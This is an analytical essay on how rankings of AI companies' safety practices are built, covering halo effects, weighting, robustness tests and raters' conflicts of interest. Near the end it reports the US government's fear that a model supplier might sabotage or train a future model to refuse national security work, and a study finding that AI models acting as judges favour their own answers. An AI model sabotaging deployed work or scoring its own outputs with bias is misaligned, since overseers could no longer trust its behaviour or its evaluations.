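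These figures are consistent with a halo effect in the safety index but do not prove one. A company that takes risk seriously may well do so in testing, policy and disclosure alike, and averaging several experts' grades smooths out differences that would lower the correlations. The halo explanation does fit the lower correlation for Current Harms, the domain that relies most on outside test results, because a general impression of a company has less effect on grades based on such results. Current Harms has an average correlation of 0.72 with the other five domains, which average 0.92 with one another. But it also covers how models behave, while the other domains mostly cover what companies do, so a lower correlation would be natural even without a halo effect.

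SaferAI's lower figure may be partly due to its procedure. Its researchers had to support each score with a quotation from the framework where possible, which makes it harder to reward a company for its reputation. Ali and colleagues recommend a similar rule, as well as assessing different qualities in separate sessions or with specialist panels and randomizing the order of presentation.

For a governance ranking, this means giving raters every company's passages on one indicator, in random order and without names, before moving on to the next. Hiding names won't always work, because anyone who follows the industry will recognise the phrase "responsible scaling policy" as Anthropic's. A ranker can measure how much the names affect scores by showing them to half the raters and comparing the two sets of scores. Whatever the procedure, the ranker should keep each rater's original scores, which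 are needed to check properly for agreement between raters and for a halo effect.

### What the new laws will add

Three American state laws will give raters more evidence over the next two years. The Future of Life Institute already describes their main provisions to its graders as background, not as a scoring standard. The dates and duties in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

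| Law | Starts | Main addition to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers |

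The requirement to publish frameworks will mostly reduce missing evidence. California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally, according to Stelling and colleagues. This should help with a serious gap. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and that OpenAI finished some of that testing after its staff were already using the model widely. Once a law requires a document, raters can also more confidently treat its absence as a failure.

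As more companies comply, a yes-or-no indicator for having a framework will no longer distinguish between them, and raters will have to judge what the frameworks contain. The incident reports will be useful to outsiders only if the authorities or the companies publish them in enough detail to compare.

The Illinois audits could add the most, because an auditor with access to internal records can check whether a company follows its own framework, which outsiders can rarely do. The audits won't be available until at least 2028, and their value will depend on who does them and how much of the results becomes public. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. Raters should record the auditor's ties to the company, the audit's scope and its findings, rather than just give a company a point for being audited.

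In the 2025 transparency index, companies earned only 15% of the points for describing the properties of their data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues aligned the index's indicators with the EU's official template, and they expect scores to rise in the 2026 edition.

These laws may also create a new disclosure bias. New York's requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a large company will have to publish documents that a smaller rival can keep private or never write. If raters count those documents without noting which were legally required, they may mistake a difference in legal duties for a difference in how responsibly the companies behave.

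## Choosing weights and testing the order

Once raters have scored each domain, the ranker has to combine the scores into one number. The usual way is a weighted average. With domain scores x₁ to xₙ, and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1,

weighted average = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights and the decision to average are both judgements. These choices determine which company comes first in SaferAI's rating of safety frameworks, but they hardly affect the top three in the Future of Life Institute's index.

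### Three ways to set weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice. Stelling and colleagues weight SaferAI's four dimensions equally, and the Future of Life Institute averages its six domains. Equal weighting assumes that every domain matters as much as every other, though it looks neutral. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, argue that the United Nations' Human Development Index depends on values both in choosing health, education and income and in treating them as equally important.

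The effect of equal weights also depends on where the ranker draws the boundaries between domains. The Future of Life Institute's domains contain between four and ten indicators. Existential Safety, with four, and Information Sharing, with ten, each count for a sixth of the total (17%). If all 37 indicators had equal weight instead, Existential Safety would count for 11% and Information Sharing for 27%. If SaferAI split its governance dimension in two and kept equal weights, governance would count for 40% of the total instead of 25%.

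A second approach, called "budget allocation", is to have each expert divide 100 points among the domains. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for the first edition of the index, which ranks countries. The current edition keeps the same logic and gives 60% to AI policy, 30% to enabling conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% to the work of civil society groups. Civil society gets a low weight partly because its influence on policy is indirect and partly because the data on it are uneven. A reader who sees only "10%" cannot tell how much of the low weight reflects importance and how much reflects poor evidence. It would be clearer to let the weight express importance and to show poor evidence as a range of scores.

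A ranking with equal weights at the top level can also use experts' weights below it. SaferAI's ranking does this, because Stelling and colleagues weight their 65 criteria by how important they judge each one to be.

The third approach derives the weights from the data, often with principal component analysis, the technique Ren and colleagues used for their capability score. Paruolo and colleagues object that this technique sets weights to make the final scores vary as much as possible, regardless of each indicator's importance. In a governance ranking, for example, most indicators might rise and fall together because they all reflect how much a company publishes, while the power of safety staff to stop a release varies independently. The analysis would then give that power little weight, however much it matters.

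### A one-point lead that depends on the weights

SaferAI's scores show how little it can take to change an order. The averages in the table use equal weights.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.25 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.25 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24.25 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.25 |
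| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20.50 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18.25 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 17.75 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16.00 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 15.50 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11.00 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10.00 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7.75 |

OpenAI leads Anthropic on identifying and analysing risks, and Anthropic leads on treating them and on governance. Suppose the first two dimensions together carry a share t of the total, split equally, and the last two split the rest equally. OpenAI's average on the first two is 6.5 points higher, and Anthropic's average on the last two is 8.5 points higher, so

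Anthropic's lead = 8.5 × (1 − t) − 6.5 × t = 8.5 − 15t

The lead disappears when t is 8.5/15, or about 57%. OpenAI therefore comes first if identification and analysis count for 29% each and the other two for 21% each.

Either set of weights is defensible. Identification and analysis come first in the process, and a company cannot control a risk it has never looked for. But treatment and governance are the steps that stop a dangerous release.

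The one technical argument against giving the first two more weight is that this may count one quality twice, because the scores for identification and analysis have a correlation of 0.91 across the twelve companies. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, found this problem in the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries by the news company Tortoise. Research had the largest weight of the seven criteria, 26%, although its correlations with development and commercial ventures were both about 0.85. But a high correlation can also mean that careful companies do both things well, so the argument isn't conclusive.

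These scores also have a date. SaferAI assessed the framework that Anthropic published in May 2025, and Anthropic replaced it in February 2026.

### Stated weight and real influence

Paruolo and colleagues show that an indicator's weight can be a poor guide to how much it affects the final order. In their example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the scores are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1, publications account for seven ninths (78%) of the variation in the total. Teaching and administration account for one ninth each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these two, which must be a slip, because the three shares have to add up to one.) Teaching has little effect on the order because most staff get similar marks for it.

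The dean can fix this by standardising the three scores so that they have the same spread, as Ren and colleagues did with their benchmarks. But correlation between the scores can still distort the result. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for both teaching and administration but only 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching, although the weights are equal.

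Paruolo and colleagues recommend this squared correlation when the relationship is roughly a straight line, and a more general version when it is curved. The squared correlation estimates how much less the total would vary, on average, if everyone had the same score on that indicator. In the 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the influence. Weights are "little more than cosmetic" when indicators are as closely related as those in the 2009 Human Development Index. Its weights ran from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for income, yet fixing any one of the four indicators would have cut the variation in the total by between 78% and 84%.

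The same measure for SaferAI's rating is 0.79 for treatment, 0.70 for governance, 0.67 for identification and 0.60 for analysis. Governance scores vary more widely (7 to 49) than analysis scores (5 to 28). A company one standard deviation above the average on governance gains about 3.1 points overall, compared with 1.8 for analysis. Standardising all four dimensions removes this difference and puts OpenAI narrowly ahead of Anthropic.

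There are good reasons not to standardise here. SaferAI scores every criterion on the same scale with the same written levels, so a score of 50% is intended to mean something similar in every dimension. Standardising would also make a company's score change whenever a competitor joined or left the ranking. It makes more sense when indicators use different units, such as a count of audits and a percentage.

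Principal component analysis cannot settle the order either, because the ranker still has to choose whether to standardise the scores first. On SaferAI's original scores, it gives about two thirds of the total weight to treatment and governance, which favours Anthropic. On standardised scores, it gives each dimension between 23% and 27%, and OpenAI leads.

### How far strength can offset weakness

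A weighted average lets a company make up for any weakness. With equal weights, a point lost on analysis costs exactly as much as a point gained on governance brings in, even if analysis is already close to zero. The geometric mean limits this by multiplying the scores instead of adding them:

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

With two equally weighted domains, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two scores. A company scoring 50 in both domains has an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean of 50. A company scoring 90 and 10 also has an arithmetic mean of 50, but its geometric mean is √900, or 30.

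Under the geometric mean, the lower a score is, the more points a company needs elsewhere to offset losing one point from it. With equal weights, Anthropic would need about 2.3 (49/21) extra points on governance to offset the loss of one point on analysis. The geometric mean therefore reverses the top two places in SaferAI's rating, giving OpenAI 33.0 for its more even scores and Anthropic 32.4. The strictest rule, which counts only a company's lowest score, would also put OpenAI ahead, by 28 to 21.

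*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) classifies these methods by how much compensation each allows. The weighted average allows full compensation, the geometric mean allows partial compensation, and the lowest score allows none.

When each domain depends on the others, there is a strong case for limiting how far a high score in one can offset a low score in another. Good governance, for example, does little against a risk that the company never identified. But the geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so a small improvement in a very low score can raise it a lot. If xAI raised its treatment score from 5% to 10%, its average would rise by 1.25 points and it would stay in eighth place. Its geometric mean would rise by 2.6 points, moving it from ninth place to seventh, even though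 10% on SaferAI's scale still means that a framework barely acknowledges a subject.

Zeros are a bigger problem, because a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. If a rater gives zero for missing documents, one undisclosed policy would cancel out all of the company's other scores. Adeleke and colleagues avoid this in their tests by adding 50 to each score before taking the geometric mean and subtracting 50 afterwards, which also brings the result closer to an ordinary average. The same adjustment to SaferAI's scores puts Anthropic back in front, by 33.5 to 33.2, so the choice of how much to add can also decide first place.

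A ranker who considers some failures unacceptable can cap the score of any company that commits them. For example, a company without a published safety framework could score no more than 40. The Global Index on Responsible AI applies a milder penalty. It multiplies a country's final score by 0.96 if the government uses one AI system that poses an unacceptable risk, and the multiplier falls to 0.90 for four or more. A cap is easier to explain than a geometric mean because readers can see which failure caused it. But it needs solid evidence, since one wrong finding could drop a company many places in the ranking.

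### Weights in the AI Safety Index

Weights matter much less at the top of the Future of Life Institute's index. These are its domain grades from July 2026:

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
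| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Anthropic equals or beats OpenAI in every column, and OpenAI equals or beats Google DeepMind in every column. No set of weights can therefore rank Anthropic below OpenAI, or OpenAI below Google DeepMind.

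However, the letter grades don't show small differences in score. The institute reports that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, although both companies have a C+. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to 2.7, so OpenAI's lead must be less than 0.4. Anthropic leads by 0.38 overall, so its lead across the other five domains must average at least 0.46. Even if OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment were close to 0.4, it would come first overall only if that domain carried more than half the total weight.

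Further down, the weights have more effect. Meta beats Alibaba Cloud in four domains and ties with it in Existential Safety, but Alibaba has a C− for Current Harms to Meta's D−. On the institute's scale that is 1.7 against 0.7, a lead of 1.0 for Alibaba. Meta's average lead over the other five domains is 0.64. If Current Harms carries a share w and the others split the rest equally, Alibaba passes Meta when

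1.0 × w > 0.64 × (1 − w)

which is true once w exceeds about 39%. Because the letters round the scores down, the exact threshold could be anywhere from 38% to 49%. Someone choosing a model for a public chatbot might well give current harms that much weight, but it would be hard to justify in a ranking meant to cover six subjects.

Alibaba Cloud equals or beats Z.ai in every letter grade, yet Z.ai ranks higher overall because it leads by 0.01 in the unrounded scores. Readers cannot check this order, or test it with other weights, unless the institute publishes the domain scores as numbers.

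A geometric mean would be a poor choice for these grades. If an F counted as zero, the six of nine companies with at least one F would all score zero. Meta would tie with Mistral despite having better grades in five of the six domains. The zeros are partly an effect of rounding, since an F covers every score below 0.7. Mistral's overall score is 0.33, so its five Fs can't all be true zeros.

The order of the top three is stable mainly because the domain scores agree so closely, as the four indicators in the Human Development Index did. If part of that agreement comes from a halo effect, the order is less robust than it looks, because changing the weights only shifts importance among scores that reflect the same overall impression.

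### A procedure for testing an order

A robustness test shows how much an order depends on choices that another competent ranker might have made differently. It can be done in six steps:

1. List the choices before looking at the results, including the weights, the type of mean, any standardisation and the treatment of missing answers.
2. Set plausible alternatives for each choice. For weights, this could be any combination in which every domain gets at least 15%.
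3. Recompute the whole order for every combination of alternatives, or for several thousand random ones if there are too many.
4. Leave out each indicator in turn, and then each domain.
5. Repeat the calculation with scores moved up or down at random, by about as much as independent scorers disagree.
6. Report each company's range of ranks, and how often each pair of neighbours changes places.

The Global Index on Responsible AI is a useful model for most of these steps. Its test combined seven ways of putting indicators on a common scale, three sets of weights and two types of mean to produce 42 rankings of 135 countries. Five more rankings used only the countries' positions or pairwise comparisons, bringing the total to 47. The type of mean mattered most, especially when the test combined a geometric mean with equal weights. Leaving out single indicators mattered much less. Removing the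 most influential one, the share of low-carbon energy, moved countries by a total of 34 places across the whole ranking.

Adeleke and colleagues publish a range beside each country's rank. Norway ranked first throughout. China ranked 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa ranked 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th. These lopsided ranges show that the chosen method ranked China unusually high and South Africa unusually low.

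The published ranges are narrower than the full ranges, though, because they come from only 15 of the 47 rankings, those closest to the index's own method, and leave out each country's highest and lowest result. The 15 don't include the rankings that used geometric means, which changed the order most. Adeleke and colleagues explain this choice openly, and it makes the ranges easier to interpret, but a ranker who does the same should also publish the full range.

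SaferAI's four dimension scores are enough to run a small version of the test on its rating. The table below covers eleven rankings: the original, four that double the weight of one dimension, four that leave one dimension out, one that uses standardised scores and one that uses a geometric mean. Tied companies share the better rank.

| Company | Rank by average | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1–2 |
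| OpenAI | 2 | 1–2 |
| G42 | 3 | 3–5 |
| Meta | 4 | 3–6 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 3–6 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 4–9 |
| Amazon | 7 | 6–7 |
| xAI | 8 | 5–9 |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 7–9 |
| Magic | 10 | 10–11 |
| Naver | 11 | 10–12 |
| Cohere | 12 | 11–12 |

Anthropic comes first in six of the eleven orders and OpenAI in five. Microsoft moves the most, from fourth when identification is left out to ninth when treatment is left out.

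A range shows the extremes but not how common they are. Campello and colleagues therefore drew random weights thousands of times and recorded how often each country took each place. The United States and China held the top two places in the combined order under every method the researchers used to allow for correlated criteria. The United Kingdom, fourth in Tortoise's original index, came seventh. They also found that moving one percentage point of weight from one criterion to another in the original index was enough to make Canada and South Korea change places.

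In SaferAI's rating, Anthropic leads under 57% of the possible combinations of weights and OpenAI under 43%, if all combinations are equally likely. If every dimension must carry at least 15%, Anthropic's share rises to 71%. These figures show how widely people could disagree about the weights before the order changed, not how likely it is that Anthropic manages risk better. They assume the scores themselves are correct.

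### When to publish tiers or separate scores

A single order is reasonable when it stays the same under nearly all the plausible alternatives. The order of the top three companies in the AI Safety Index meets that standard for weights, at least by their letter grades. The order of Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's rating does not, and a ranker who published them as first and second would be presenting a preference about weights as a finding about the companies.

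Tiers are better when companies change places within a group but rarely leave it. In the eleven orders above, SaferAI's companies form three such groups. Anthropic and OpenAI always take the first two places, and Magic, Naver and Cohere always take the last three. The other seven stay in between. A ranker can still compare some companies in the middle tier without ranking all seven. For example, G42's framework scored higher than Amazon's on all four dimensions.

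Tier boundaries need as much care as the weights. Fixed limits, like those of letter grades, can separate companies with almost the same score. A boundary is better placed where few companies cross it in the robustness test, and the scores should be published too, so that readers can see which companies are close to it. Tiers should also have plain descriptions, because "top tier" sounds like approval even when the scores are low, as with SaferAI's top two companies, which both scored under 35%.

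Separate domain scores are the best choice when readers have different priorities, or when an average would hide a serious weakness. SaferAI's published totals for xAI and NVIDIA are both 16%. NVIDIA's domain scores are low but fairly even, from 11% to 23%. xAI scored 22% for identifying risks, level with Google DeepMind, but 5% for treating them, the lowest of the twelve companies. A regulator checking whether companies have committed to safeguards would want to know about that 5%, which a shared total or tier would not show.

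## The interests and views of those who rank

People who rank AI companies may have money or a job at stake, opinions about which risks matter most, or a powerful person telling them what result to produce. A financial or career tie gives a rater a reason to be generous to one company, or harsh to its rivals, wherever the evidence is unclear. A rater's opinions about risk mainly influence which indicators they choose and how they weight them, and this affects every company. People who apply political pressure usually demand a particular result, and the raters or their managers then look for a way to reach it.

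Each of these can move a score without anyone writing something false. Suppose a rater answers 100 yes-or-no questions about a company, and ten could reasonably go either way. If the rater resolves all ten in the company's favour, that adds ten points. Ten is realistic, since the two scorers of the transparency index disagreed on more than ten indicators per company. But a tie shows only that a rater had a reason to lean one way, and finding out whether they did requires looking at the scores.

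### Ties to a rated company

SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its safety framework, then ranked that framework third of twelve. SaferAI discloses this role, which could have raised G42's score in two ways. The scorers may have read the text generously because they knew its history, or the text may contain more of what SaferAI looks for because people who knew SaferAI's approach helped write it. An independent scorer who marked the same passages again could detect generosity but not the effect of the help, because the text would really contain those commitments.

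G42 leads fourth-placed Meta by 3 points on the average of four dimensions. If generosity alone explained that lead, the markers would have had to add 3 points to G42's score on every dimension, or 12 points on one. On one governance criterion, having an executive responsible for risk, Stelling and colleagues gave G42 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail, the same score as Cohere and Microsoft. This is only one of 65 criteria, but the quotations behind the other scores are also public. SaferAI could ask someone with no link to G42 to mark G42's framework again, then publish both sets of scores.

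Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say in a footnote that all scores were final before then, that Klyman had no part in the project afterwards, and that another lead author, Rishi Bommasani, independently reviewed his contributions. These precautions are sensible, but the disclosure would be more complete if it said when Klyman and Google began to discuss the job, since a tie can matter from then on. The scores show no obvious favour to Google, which lost six points between 2024 and 2025, while Amazon lost two, Anthropic five and OpenAI fourteen. But most of the indicators were new, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

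Two other cases show why a tie alone is a poor guide. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute about $10 million in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI. Anyone who inferred bias from the donation would expect the institute to be kind to xAI, but its panel failed the company. (The institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who in 2021 donated cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million.)

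The other case concerns capability. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built, but Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024. After criticism, Epoch accepted that it should have been more open. In April 2025 it tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 model and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI had announced a score of more than 25% for an earlier version that used more computing power. Epoch's result did not favour OpenAI. However, OpenAI also had access to most of the problems, which could have given it an advantage even if Epoch marked the answers honestly.

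### When the rated company pays

Credit ratings give better evidence of how payment affects a rater. Investors once paid for ratings of corporate bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) treats the years between as a natural experiment. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were on average higher than S&P's for the same bonds. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, namely those expected to bring higher fees or those with lower credit quality.

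The comparison with Moody's makes this persuasive, because if the economy had made bonds safer in 1974, both agencies' ratings should have risen.

The best-known figure about the agencies is less informative because it combines the effect of the conflict of interest with the effect of poor forecasting. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. Some of those ratings were honest mistakes, because the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

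*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) looked more directly at the agencies' judgement. It examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debts sold in slices of differing safety. For each one, it compared the size of the slice that a leading agency rated AAA with the size that the agency's own model supported. The AAA slice was often larger than the model supported, and the bundles with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. A governance ranker could publish the same comparison by showing the score its written rules produce next to the score after its raters have used their discretion.

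Among AI rankings, Arena comes closest to the credit agencies' business model. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluation services to model developers while ranking their models in public. Arena is less able to favour a customer than a credit analyst is, because the public casts the votes, but it still decides how often each model appears and how many variants a company may test. A researcher could look for an effect of the payments by comparing each customer's rank on Arena with its rank on a benchmark whose owner it doesn't pay, before and after it became a customer.

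### Campaigners as raters

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The 37 indicators in the institute's index include whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey.

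The endorsement indicator's place in the Information Sharing domain is hard to defend, because a company could publish everything it knows about its models and still oppose a ban. The Future of Life Institute groups the indicator with other voluntary steps, such as joining the safety commitments made in Seoul, but those steps commit a company to a practice, while endorsing the statement means supporting a law. The survey indicator is easier to justify, since the answers give outsiders information they would otherwise lack. It also gives companies a reason to cooperate with this particular rater.

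Neither indicator has much effect on the results. If all ten indicators in the domain counted equally, the two together could change a company's overall score by at most 0.14. That is enough to swap Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the ranking, or to bring Mistral about level with DeepSeek, but all other adjacent companies are further apart.

Existential Safety counts for much more, as one of six equal domains. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover it, and says it included the domain because prominent researchers consider planning for such risks urgent. The domain lowers every company's grade. Without it, Anthropic's overall C+ would become a B−, but the top three would keep their order. The institute's views therefore affect how poorly the industry scores more than which company ranks first, and poor grades across the industry help a campaign for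 stricter rules.

Some critics think the institute worries about the wrong dangers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued this in 2023, after the institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They said talk of hypothetical future risks drew attention away from harm that AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. One of the index's reviewers has made a related criticism, calling the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that the domain probably understates the harm, and lists self-harm, effects on education and environmental damage among the subjects that benchmarks don't cover. A ranker who shared the critics' priorities might give these subjects two domains and leave out existential risk.

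When the institute published its index in July 2025, Google DeepMind complained that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured. That is probably true of every company, and the institute concedes that its index may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. The objection would be more convincing if a company named the missing work and gave raters evidence of it.

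The institute's main defence is that seven outside experts assign the grades, rather than the institute itself. It says it chose them for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". But experts with no financial interest can still have strong opinions. David Krueger, one of the seven, initiated a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur leads an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Robert Trager advises both governments and industry leaders. The institute itself says that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

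The institute could test how much these views matter by giving the same evidence to a second panel that includes people who doubt that AI threatens human survival. If both panels ranked the companies in the same order, readers could trust the order more, even if one panel gave every company a higher grade. The institute could also have each panel grade a few invented companies to show readers what sort of conduct each panel thinks deserves a B.

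SaferAI's rating also favors a particular approach, because it takes its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The standards follow a framework by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the rating. A company that believes AI needs a different approach will lose marks. The Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's indicators for the Safety Frameworks domain of its index and draws on SaferAI's evidence, so SaferAI's view also affects a sixth of that index, although other people assign the grades.

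### How pressure ended *Doing Business*

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments advertised their positions and changed laws to rank higher. In August 2020 the Bank paused publication because of irregularities in the data, and in September 2021 it ended the report.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank and published its findings in 2021. In a draft of the 2018 edition, China had fallen to 85th place from 78th the year before. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase that needed China's support. According to the investigators, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed the team to find ways to improve China's position. The team first considered changing the method, such as by counting Hong Kong's data as part of China's. It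 then changed some of the answers behind three indicators, and the published report put China in 78th place. Georgieva, who by 2021 led the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role. The Fund's board reviewed the matter and kept her in post.

The Bank also corrected the 2020 edition. Saudi Arabia moved from 62nd to 63rd, and the United Arab Emirates stayed 16th. Azerbaijan, which the irregularities had made look considerably worse, rose from 34th to 28th. The corrected table was otherwise much like the original, so the errors seem small compared with the damage they did, which was that readers could no longer assume a country's position reflected its laws.

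*Doing Business* had faced a dispute about values years earlier. One of its indicators gave countries better scores for looser rules on hiring and firing, and trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected that this treated workers' protection as a cost. The Bank eventually removed the indicator from the ranking. Because the definition was public, anyone who disagreed with it could recalculate the ranking, which outsiders could not do when managers had answers changed in private.

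The investigators could reconstruct China's case partly because a draft and the correspondence about it survived. An AI ranker should store each version of its scores and record who asked for each change. It can also freeze its method before calculating ranks, because a proposal to change it is much more suspicious when everyone knows whom the change will help.

### The US government's designation of Anthropic

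Governments also judge AI companies, and their judgments have more force than a grade. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, a kind of rating with only two levels.

The dispute began over a contract in late 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology,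 and Hegseth announced the designation.

This account and the evidence below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after the announcement. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. It said the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms, sought a say in operational decisions, questioned one use of its technology and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

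The department used two laws, and the designations have had different fates in court:

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Purchases for national security systems | Supply-chain risks in federal purchasing |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
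| Latest position | Court granted Anthropic a permanent injunction | In force; Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and backed away from the claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed system. Its remaining fear was that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's conduct. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The department had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the restrictions already in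 place.

The appeals court considered only the other designation. In April it had refused to suspend that designation during the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). After the California ruling, the government argued that the two designations were separate actions raising different issues (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). The appeals court majority then accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work.

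The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government has a reasonable argument about trust. A buyer cannot fully inspect a model, and a supplier that objects to some military uses might train the next version to refuse them, so an army may decide that it cannot depend on that supplier. But that is a judgement about one customer's needs, and the appeals court decided whether Hegseth had acted within his powers. Neither establishes whether Anthropic manages risk worse than its competitors.

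The Future of Life Institute's panel, by contrast, criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" despite the company's two restrictions, and the institute recommended stronger safeguards. A company that removed every restriction would satisfy the Pentagon and probably lose marks in the index. Differing views about military AI explain that difference, but not the retaliation for criticism that Lin found, which would be improper whatever one thinks of the restrictions.

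A ranker who lowers a company's score for every government sanction would let the government's motives influence the ranking. It is better to read the decision behind each sanction, score any finding about the company's conduct, and record the sanction separately as a fact about where customers can use the product. That fact may matter more to a defence contractor than any governance grade.

### AI models as raters

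An AI model can read hundreds of company documents in an afternoon and has no salary or career to protect. It may still favour its own writing or the company that made it.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found signs that models favour their own answers. They had models judge pairs of answers and compared the verdicts with people's votes. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and the answers of Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, won about 25% more often when Claude v1 was the judge. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data for a firm conclusion.

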